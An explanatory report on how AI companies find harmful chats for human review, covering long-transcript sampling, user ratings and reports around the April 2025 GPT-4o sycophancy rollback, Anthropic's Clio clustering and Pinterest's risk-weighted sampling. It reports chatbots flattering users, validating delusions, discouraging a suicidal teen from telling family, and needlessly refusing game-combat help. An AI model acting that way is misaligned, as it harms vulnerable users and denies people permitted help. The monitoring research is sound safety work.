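Long chats look fifty times as productive as short ones per transcript, but they yield only a quarter more cases per hour of full reading. Most of the benefit comes from partial reading. It takes 15% of the time, so it finds more cases per hour than full reading if it catches more than 15% of the cases that full reading would. To measure that share for its own chats, a company would need one reviewer to judge a few dozen long transcripts from extracts and another to then read them in full.

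Counting cases also gives a three-week delusion the same weight as a single abusive joke. If a team weights cases by severity, reviewing long chats may be more useful than these figures suggest.

### Which parts to read

The opening of a transcript is quick to read and shows what the person wanted, but it is a poor place to look for harm that builds up. Brooks's opening was about thought experiments. The end is more useful because a reviewer who starts there sees the fully developed scenario, much as Gemini did. In this case, the reviewer would have found Brooks demanding that ChatGPT report itself. If the chat is ongoing, the end also shows the person's current state. The end can mislead, however, if the person has returned to everyday questions or continued the dangerous subject in a new chat.

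Reading flagged passages is the best way to find rare messages. The Stanford tool marked 81 messages as suicidal and 133 as violent. Two researchers read them all and confirmed 69 (85%) and 82 (62%), respectively. A random thousand messages from the same logs would have had about a 16% chance of including any of the 69 suicidal ones. Missing them would be serious, because the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about one in ten of them. But the researchers did this full check only on messages the model had marked, so they don't know how many it missed. They note that people use many euphemisms for suicide.

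Random windows guard against that gap. The chance that all of them miss a problem follows the earlier formula for clean reviews, $(1-p)^n$. With ten windows:

| Share of transcript showing the problem | Chance that ten windows miss it |
|---|---|
| 85% | almost zero |
| 25% | 6% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 1% | 90% |

The first window or two would show constant flattery but would almost never include a one-time request for a weapon. Drawing one window from each tenth of the transcript, rather than ten from anywhere, helps the reviewer follow how the conversation changed. For Brooks, that would have meant about one window for every two days.

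For a million-word transcript, a reviewer might read the first and last thousand words, five flagged passages and ten random windows, with each passage and window 500 words long. Reading these 9,500 words would take 38 minutes and leave more than 99% of the transcript unread by any stranger. To estimate how much harmful text all chats contain, the company uses only the random windows and multiplies the probability of drawing the chat by the probability of drawing a given window from it. If the company drew the chat with a probability of 1 in 100 and then drew ten of its 2,000 windows, each window had an inclusion probability of 1 in 20,000.

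### Short requests and long novels

Selection by length misses any harm that fits into a few messages. Someone who asks how to poison a relative may need only one answer. People can also avoid long chats without meaning to. Adler advises companies to nudge users to start new chats more often, and OpenAI says that it does. This may help the model's safeguards, but it also spreads a long delusion across chats that are too short for a length filter to select. One participant in the Stanford study had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality and pasted that message into one conversation after another. To notice this, a company would need to add up the lengths of linked chats, which means selecting by account again.

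Adler suggests using conceptual search, in which an AI system looks for an idea rather than particular words, to find cases similar to a known one. This method would work on chats of any length.

Most of the people a length rule over-selects are doing ordinary things at length. A novelist may spend months on one manuscript in a single chat, and a programmer may paste in thousands of lines of code. Counting only the words a user typed, or the hours spent, would exclude many of the programmers. It would exclude fewer novelists and role-players, whose chats are long because they write a lot, and who may repeatedly describe murders or declare love to a character.

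Classifiers don't reliably separate these people from users in trouble. Moore and colleagues went through many rounds of revision to make their model distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and still list misclassifications. Exempting fiction altogether would also be risky, since one of their participants started by writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

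## Selection by user ratings and reports: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also review the chats that users rate badly or report. Unlike chat length or classifier scores, this method depends on users' judgment, so it works only if people dislike the replies that harm them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that users had liked when they tried it before the release, but it flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

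### From the test results to the reversal

The first warnings came in March, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to a New York Times account carried by Khaleej Times. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it. The people who wrote were delighted with the chatbot, so a search for dissatisfied users would probably have missed their chats.

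Meanwhile, engineers preparing the April update built many candidates, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and compared them in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Users preferred the replies of a candidate that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Users' ratings had also helped to train the update. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The A/B tests also measured thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so these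 ratings were a poor check for flattery.

Staff who talked to HH had doubts. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees told the Times that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which some testers said the model "felt" slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022. Managers gave more weight to the users' positive response, which the company later called the wrong decision.

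OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and users complained immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying posts, including one from a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

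The public complaints and the A/B tests could both be accurate, because an A/B test averages over everyone and a serious effect on a few people barely changes the average. At the 0.07% rate that OpenAI later estimated for signs of psychosis or mania, a test group of 100,000 would include about 70 people with those signs. If everyone rated once and all 70 switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points. Some people who posted complaints, by contrast, were trying to expose the fault and asked questions that a sensible adviser would say no to.

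The complaints led OpenAI to withdraw only the most blatant version. It went back to its late-March model, which Altman also considered too sycophantic. Allan Brooks's three-week delusion came in May, after the reversal. Flattery too subtle to look ridiculous in a screenshot probably attracts fewer public complaints, even if it does as much harm to someone who believes it.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later committed to blocking a release over testers' negative impressions, even when the A/B test results look good.

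### Ratings, reports and messages

Companies often lump together three kinds of user feedback that come from different people at different times.

| Signal | Who sends it | When | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The user in the chat | Usually soon after the reply | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a known chat |
| Formal report | The user, or anyone who finds the content | After suspecting a violation | An alleged violation, often with a link |
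| Message | Users, relatives, victims | Often days or months later | A personal account, sometimes without the chat |

Users can rate a response with one tap, so companies get many ratings, but a thumbs-down may mean only that some code didn't run. A formal report is more specific, but OpenAI cautions that the categories in its EU figures are what reporters alleged, and its reviewers sometimes find a different violation or none. Messages to the company take the longest to read, and the people who read them may not work on safety, as Brooks found.

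In ChatGPT, ratings and reports overlap. According to OpenAI's reporting instructions, a user reports a conversation from inside the product by tapping thumbs-down, choosing to select an issue and then picking "Safety or Legal concern". A user who likes a dangerous answer has no reason to tap thumbs-down.

### Reporting without bystanders

On a social network, most of the people who see a harmful post didn't write it, and any of them can report it. If a thousand people see a post and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99%. Only one person sees a private chat, so at the same rate the chance of a report is 0.5%.

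The real chance is often even lower, because that witness may see no reason to report the conversation or be unable to. A person who asks for help with a fraud and gets it is satisfied. A person whose delusion the chatbot confirms thinks the reply is helpful. Someone in a suicidal crisis may recognise that the conversation is bad for them but be in no state to report it. Adam Raine, a California teenager, talked to ChatGPT about suicide from March 2025 and took his life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

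Once a user shares a chat, anyone with the link can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. OpenAI also has a public web form, *Report Content*, where it asks for direct links to the material if the reporter has them, but a relative worried about someone's private chats usually has no link to give.

An outsider may instead be able to send the company a notice of abuse, as a lawsuit filed in April 2026 describes. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a San Francisco woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of clinical-looking reports about her supposed psychological defects. He sent them to her friends, family and colleagues, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). On 13 November 2025 she sent OpenAI a notice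 that identified the user as her stalker and warned that the chatbot was feeding his delusions. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised to act and never followed up. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. After she sued, OpenAI announced that it had suspended the relevant accounts.

She had never seen his chats and knew of them mainly through the documents and emails he sent. But she knew that he was harassing a real person, which a reviewer can't learn from a transcript. According to Edelson PC, an automated system had already deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day a human reviewer decided that this was a mistake, and OpenAI restored the account the day after that. If these allegations are true, her notice gave OpenAI new evidence on a case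 it had closed and could have reopened with one account review.

If a company acted on every such message, a jealous partner or business rival could falsely accuse someone to have strangers read that person's chats. The company can reduce this risk by asking for evidence, such as the documents in this case, and by starting with the chats that match that evidence.

People may also stop reporting if nobody answers. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and obtained harmful replies about self-harm and eating disorders. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how the researchers then reported 20 of these replies one by one through the web form. Within two weeks they received one answer, which didn't say which report it was about. All 20 reports came from one account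 on one day, so the result isn't a reliable estimate of OpenAI's response rate. OpenAI may also have acted on some of the reports without replying.

### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

The best evidence that users approve of risky replies comes from Anthropic's data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for those that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead to actions that don't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether the person was misled.

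One Claude model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the chat could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

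In a severe case of the first kind, Claude confirms a delusion or provides made-up information, so the figure isn't limited to people losing touch with reality. The ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but an error of one level could turn a moderate case into a severe one, and for beliefs, moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones. The first filter missed a little over a tenth of the relevant chats.

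Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, chats with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated chat.

This means that a reviewer who reads only thumbs-down chats will see fewer of these cases than one who draws rated chats at random. If $u$ is the share of all ratings that are positive and $u_a$ the share among affected chats, then

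$$\frac{P(\text{affected}\mid\text{thumbs-down})}{P(\text{affected})}=\frac{1-u_a}{1-u}$$

With hypothetical rates of 70% and 80%, the result is two thirds. Reviewers who chose transcripts by bad ratings would then get a third less yield than if they ignored the ratings.

Ratings fell below average when users regretted what they had done. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still rated their chats better than average. A thumbs-down therefore seems useful for finding harm that the user has recognised, but not the delusions that most need someone else's attention.

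Signs of such consequences were rare in the main sample, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for regretted actions. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because they could count a case only when the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

User feedback is also a poor measure of change over time. The share of rated chats with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the chats got worse or different people were rating them. As models improve, for example, users have fewer mistakes to complain about. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated chats are disempowering and 500 are complaints about mistakes. If those complaints halve, the disempowering share rises from 3% to 4%, even though there are still 30 disempowering chats.

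When a user gives a rating, Anthropic also receives the full text of the conversation, without the user's name. Reviewing rated chats is therefore less intrusive for the user than opening chats nobody has flagged, but a partner or relative discussed in the chat has not agreed to share it.

### Who reports

Little public evidence shows which users report more. OpenAI groups the EU notices it publishes by alleged violation, which doesn't show the reporters' ages or how comfortable they are with technology. CCDH's test used a fictional teenager, so it can't show how often real teenagers report.

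When people opened OpenAI's help page on reporting shared links with the language set to Malay, they saw a notice that the article wasn't available in that language, followed by the English text. This language barrier probably discourages some reports, but the missing translation doesn't show how many. Inexperienced users may also not realize that a thumbs-down leads to a safety report.

A company could measure how reporting rates differ between languages by using harmful chats it has already confirmed by means other than user reports. For example, if users had reported 40 of 2,000 confirmed harmful chats in English and 4 of 1,000 in Malay, the reporting rates would be 2% and 0.4%. Equal numbers of harmful chats would produce five times as many reports in English, and a team that chose chats to review based on reports would neglect Malay speakers. The comparison covers only harms that the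 company's other methods can find, but it would still be a reason to reserve some reviews for languages with few reports.

### What reports add and what their number hides

Reports and messages can reveal a harm before a company has a classifier for it. When the strange emails reached Altman, OpenAI's investigators weren't yet searching chats for psychological distress. The emails, the reaction to HH and the research on heavy users together led the company to see the problem. People can also describe what happened after the chat ended, which the transcript may not show. Times reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died.

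The number of reports can be a poor measure of how common harmful chats are. Suppose 1,000 of a million chats are harmful, and users report 2% of the harmful ones and 0.05% of the others. The company receives about 520 reports, of which only 20 concern harmful chats. If the number of harmful chats doubles, the total rises by just 4%, to about 540. If the company instead makes the report button easier to find and everyone reports twice as often, the total doubles with no change in the number of harmful chats.

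Those 520 reports are still worth reading because about 4% of them concern a harmful chat, nearly forty times the rate in a random sample. However, they cover only one in fifty harmful chats.

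## Selection by topic cluster: Anthropic's Clio

User reports can uncover a harm that no classifier covers, but only if someone recognises it and complains. Anthropic's tool Clio lets staff notice unfamiliar uses of Claude without waiting for a complaint. It sorts a large sample of conversations into clusters with similar content, and analysts read a short description of each cluster instead of the conversations. Anthropic published the method in December 2024 and renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

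### From conversations to clusters

Clio usually starts with a random sample of conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A small, cheap version of Claude answers the same questions about each one, such as what the user asked for and in which language. Anthropic calls the answers facets. The facet describing the user's request is in English and at most two sentences long, and the model is told to leave out names, places and other identifying details.

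A second model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "fix a blocked sink" and "clear a clogged drain" end up close together even though they share almost no words.

A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters. It places $k$ centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries and repeats until little changes. The procedure tries to make this sum as small as possible:

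$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster. Anthropic keeps its values of $k$ secret because people running many accounts could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without forming their own cluster.

Next, a larger version of Claude names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest ones outside it, so the description distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. Claude then groups similar clusters under broader headings and repeats this until a few dozen headings cover thousands of clusters. Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map.

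Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, nearly all of it for the first step. At two minutes per conversation, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to read them.

### Minimum sizes and other privacy measures

Clio has four privacy measures when Anthropic uses it for research. Anthropic instructs the model to omit private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a cluster. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Without the account minimum, one person with 200 chats about their own lawsuit could fill a cluster alone. Finally, Claude checks the finished descriptions and removes any that are too specific.

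Tamkin and colleagues don't give the minimum numbers of accounts and conversations. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, used Clio to match conversations to work tasks and excluded any task with fewer than 5 accounts or 15 conversations. Anthropic may use different minimums elsewhere.

A minimum group size doesn't always hide a small group. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if Anthropic withholds the figure for high frustration, a reader can work out that it is one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps reveal something about an identifiable person or group.

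Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy measures on 5,000 conversations by having Claude rate how identifying the text was at three stages. Claude found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Private information included details that could identify a person or a small organisation.

These results depend on the model following its instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, point out that Clio therefore offers no formal guarantee, and that its protections may work less well with a future model. They propose a system with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the output much. If $x$ and $x'$ are two datasets that differ by one conversation, then for any set of possible outputs $E$

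$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

where $M$ is the system and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. To achieve this, the system writes its descriptions from a fixed list of keywords instead of from summaries. Analysts lose detail, which is a serious drawback if they are looking for a harm that nobody has put on the list.

### Tests on conversations with known topics

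To check whether the clusters reflect what people discussed, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 ordinary topics, so that they knew the topic of each one. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. The researchers think the lower accuracy is partly because Claude was evasive about harmful material, including when writing the test conversations, and partly because some topics overlapped.

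The ordinary conversations were in 15 languages, and accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. With about 1,300 conversations per language, each figure has a margin of error of just over one percentage point. The gap between English and Georgian is probably real, but most of the differences between the other languages could be due to chance. These results don't cover the harmful topics, so they can't show whether Clio recognises harm equally well in every language.

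Real chats are messier than ones Claude writes. When people checked 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, they judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The summaries usually kept the more harmful requests, which helps a safety team. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

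### Where concern ratings and classifier flags disagree

Clio can help reviewers find where Anthropic's safety classifiers may be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 randomly chosen conversations was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed were the useful ones for finding possible classifier errors.

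| Cluster or topic | Concern rating | Classifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| Translating sexually explicit text | High | Often missing |
| Uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence | High | 60% of conversations |
| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | High | 31% of conversations |
| Résumés and job applications | Low | Often wrong |
| Programming related to security or networks | Low | Wrong in several clusters |
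| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons | Low | Often wrong |

The translation requests are the clearest case of missed harm. Anthropic's rules prohibited sexually explicit content in any language, but the classifiers often failed to flag requests for Claude to translate it. A reviewer who read only flagged conversations would have seen few of these requests.

Résumés may have triggered false alarms because they contain personal details, which also appear in attempts to track someone down. Security questions can resemble hacking, and the game's combat statistics may have been flagged because they list weapons and the damage they do. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reports that Claude had also been refusing to help players plan their attacks, and that Anthropic's trust and safety team refined its classifiers after hearing of the problem.

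When the concern rating and the classifiers disagree, either could be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern rating as correct because it had agreed well with human ratings of the 200 real conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84). But the rating measures how worrying a conversation is, not whether it breaks a rule. The instructions give possible self-harm as an example of a 4, so a cluster of people asking for help with suicidal thoughts could look like a classifier failure even if none of them had broken a rule. Likewise, the 31% figure for role-play doesn't mean that the classifiers missed the other 69%, because some of those conversations may have been allowed, and someone has to read a few to find out.

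The comparison also can't reveal harm that both measures miss. Those conversations would get a low rating and no flag, like the harmless majority.

### Abuse spread across many accounts

Clusters can also reveal abuse that no single conversation shows. In 2024 Anthropic found a large cluster in which many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Any website owner might ask for these, and none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. According to Platformer, the accounts appeared as an isolated group on Clio's map because they did almost nothing else and worded their requests in the same way. Investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to a spam network and removed them.

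In a second case, many accounts used an identical complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for one such violation, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In a third, investigators traced heavy traffic from several accounts to people reselling access to Claude.

The spam would probably have seemed harmless if each conversation had been reviewed on its own. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it also caught attempts that a search for matching text would have missed because their formats varied.

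Anthropic also narrows the sample when it expects problems. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations related to American politics, which Clio then clustered. Most were harmless, but staff looked more closely at some clusters and removed accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

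### From a cluster to individual accounts

These investigations required staff to know whose conversations were in a cluster. For safety work, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final check of the descriptions, and it can link the results to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results.

According to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's blog post announcing the tool, the trust and safety team can identify accounts in a cluster for individual review if the cluster's title suggests a likely violation, such as "incite hateful behavior". Designated staff then read conversations. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

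Clio can therefore be used for research without anyone reading raw conversations, but the enforcement work that follows from it does require people to read them. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* makes the same distinction and refers to "a different version of Clio" for safety. The privacy tests offer little reassurance about that version because it has no minimum cluster size, so a cluster can describe a single person.

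Clustering can still reduce how much staff read, since they can dismiss thousands of harmless clusters by their titles. The loss of privacy falls on everyone whose conversations resemble the abuse. A shop owner who asked for search keywords in September 2024 could have been placed in the spammers' cluster, and an investigator might have had to open the account to see that the owner was not a spammer.

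### What clusters miss

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 involves some dangerous request, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three, far below the 15 that Handa and colleagues required.

Dropping the minimum doesn't solve this. K-means puts every conversation in some cluster, so the two or three would probably join the nearest large topic, such as chemistry homework. The cluster's average concern rating would hide them too. If 99 conversations are rated 1 and one is rated 5, the average is 1.04. A company can find that conversation by sorting individual ratings, but that is selecting by score again.

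Summaries can also be wrong, since the model may misread slang or sarcasm, or invent details. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster. When someone spends an hour on a spreadsheet and then asks how to stalk a former partner, the conversation may appear only under spreadsheets if the summary leaves out the second request.

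Clio can also make harm look worse than it is. Its instructions tell Claude to prefer cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Anthropic warns that legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice" and simple agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault in all of them unless "nothing" is an allowed answer. The 2024 accuracy tests don't cover such questions because they measured only how well Clio identified topics.

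### Adding a random draw

Conversations that analysts choose by cluster title aren't a probability sample, even though Clio's input was a random sample. Cluster size is also a poor measure of prevalence, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for this.

A company can get an inclusion probability for each conversation by treating the clusters as strata and drawing some conversations at random from each. In the invented example of a million conversations, the low-score stratum held 950,000 conversations, 150 of them harmful, and Neyman allocation gave it 706 reviews. Suppose 60 of the 150 are translation requests in one cluster of 2,000. The company could use 100 of the 706 reviews on that cluster and 606 on the rest of the stratum.

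| | No clusters | Suspicious cluster separate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in the cluster | about 1 | 100 |
| Reviews in the rest of the stratum | about 705 | 606 |
| Harmful conversations found | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Standard error for the stratum | 449 | 377 |

The same number of reviews finds about thirty times as many harmful conversations and gives a better estimate. The estimate is valid even if the cluster's name is inaccurate, because the weights depend only on how many conversations the cluster holds and how many the reviewers draw. But the company has to finalise the clusters before the reviewers begin. The gain depends on harm being concentrated in a cluster that analysts can recognise as suspicious.

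### The 2026 runs for outside researchers

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool (Anthropic, 2026). The groups were a Stanford laboratory studying how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory studying how people feel while using it, and METR, which evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations.

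Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it. They shared most descriptions of misuse, but edited or removed those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude one question, which Anthropic withdrew because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic's safeguards team also receives clusters that show violations, so a research study can prompt a safety investigation.

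Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute in *CLIOPATRA* that this settles the matter. They attacked their own copy of Clio, which they ran on a mix of invented medical chats and public chats. In samples of about 1,000 chats processed by Claude models, an attacker who already knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could name the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing. In samples of 100,000, even an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease with confidence in only 2% of cases. But Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of the descriptions that had leaked a disease.

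The attack requires planting conversations in the sample. Anthropic considers this possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because it announces the dates of a study only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people involved in a study, or their acquaintances, might know enough to try. The larger samples in the pilot probably make success even rarer, but the result is a good reason not to rely on the automated check alone.

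Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. This will protect people better but hide more rare harms from outside researchers. If hateful threats were as common as in OpenAI's 2022 traffic (0.017%), a sample of 250,000 conversations would include about 42. If each came from a different user and all fell into one cluster, that cluster would appear under a minimum of 5 users but be hidden under a minimum of 50.

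## Random sampling weighted by risk: Pinterest's daily measurement

Clio starts from a uniform sample of conversations, so a harm that is rare in the traffic is about as rare in the sample. Pinterest, where people save and share images and videos called Pins, instead draws a sample that favours risky Pins and then corrects for that bias. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which the company has run daily for more than a year. The system measures how much violating content people see and isn't meant to find particular Pins to remove.

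### What Pinterest measures and how it draws the sample

Pinterest's target is the share of a day's views that went to violating content. If Pin $j$ had $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 if it violates a policy and 0 if it doesn't, the target is

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

A violating Pin that nobody saw adds nothing to this figure, and one with a million views counts a million times.

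Each Pin that had at least one view gets a weight:

$$w = C^{\nu}(s^{\gamma} + \varepsilon)$$

Here $s$ is a risk score from the classifiers that Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. Pins without a score, such as very new ones, can get the day's median. The company chooses the other three values.

| Parameter | What it controls | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ | How much views raise a Pin's chance | Views make no difference |
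| $\gamma$ | How much the risk score raises it | The score makes no difference |
| $\varepsilon$ | The weight left to a Pin with a score of zero | Such a Pin has no chance at all |

A Pin's chance of selection in a single draw, $p$, is its weight, $w$, divided by the sum of all the weights. To draw the sample, a program gives each Pin a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, calculates $-\ln(U)/w$ and keeps the Pins with the smallest results. A high weight makes a small result more likely. The program needs only one pass through the day's tens of millions of Pins and doesn't have to hold them all in memory.

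A language model then labels the sampled Pins, and Pinterest estimates the prevalence as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

Dividing by $p$ corrects for oversampling risky Pins, as the Horvitz–Thompson weights do. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published this version of the weighting in 1943 for sampling that can pick the same item twice. Pinterest's program never repeats a Pin, but with so many Pins the results are nearly the same.

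### Four Pins by hand

Suppose Pinterest had only four Pins and set $\nu = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Pin | Views $C$ | Score $s$ | Weight $w$ | Chance $p$ | $C/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 6,000 | 0.01 | 120 | 20% | 30,000 |
| Garden photo | 3,000 | 0.03 | 120 | 20% | 15,000 |
| Swimwear advert | 800 | 0.19 | 160 | 26.7% | 3,000 |
| Explicit photo | 200 | 0.99 | 200 | 33.3% | 600 |

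Only the explicit photo violates the rules. It had 200 of the 10,000 views, so the true prevalence is 2%. A draw weighted by views alone would pick this photo 2% of the time, but including the risk score in the weight raises that to a third.

Now suppose that 30 draws, with repeats allowed, match these chances exactly. The sample contains the recipe six times, the garden six times, the advert eight times and the explicit photo ten times. A third of the sample violates the rules, but the estimate comes out right:

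$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{10 \times 600}{6 \times 30{,}000 + 6 \times 15{,}000 + 8 \times 3{,}000 + 10 \times 600} = \frac{6{,}000}{300{,}000} = 2\%$$

The estimate varies with the sample drawn. If the recipe were drawn three times and the advert eleven, the estimate would be 2.7%. Each draw of the recipe adds 30,000 to the denominator, so a few draws more or fewer change the estimate noticeably.

The example also shows that $\varepsilon$ can provide a random floor. It contributes 100 of the total weight of 600 (0.01 for each of the 10,000 views), regardless of score. In effect, one draw in six follows views alone, so no Pin can count for more than six times as much in the estimate as it would if every draw followed views alone. In the paper's simulation, $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, which keeps every Pin's chance of selection above zero but provides almost no floor.

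### How far to favour risky Pins

Over a year of daily runs, Pinterest compared its method with sampling by views alone. With the same number of labels, the share of violating Pins in the samples from Pinterest's method was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high in three policy areas. The company keeps the actual rates confidential.

A sample with more violations doesn't always give a better estimate. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violating, and drew 10,000 at a time with different values of $\gamma$. They repeated each draw 500 times to see how widely the estimates scattered. (The 100%, 5% and 1.85 below come from calculations based on the simulation's settings and results.)

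| $\gamma$ | Violating share of sample | Effective share of sample | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 43% | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 2.9 |

Raising $\gamma$ from 0, where the draw ignores the score, to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 and more than one and a half times as wide as at 0, and the average estimate was 7.5% too high.

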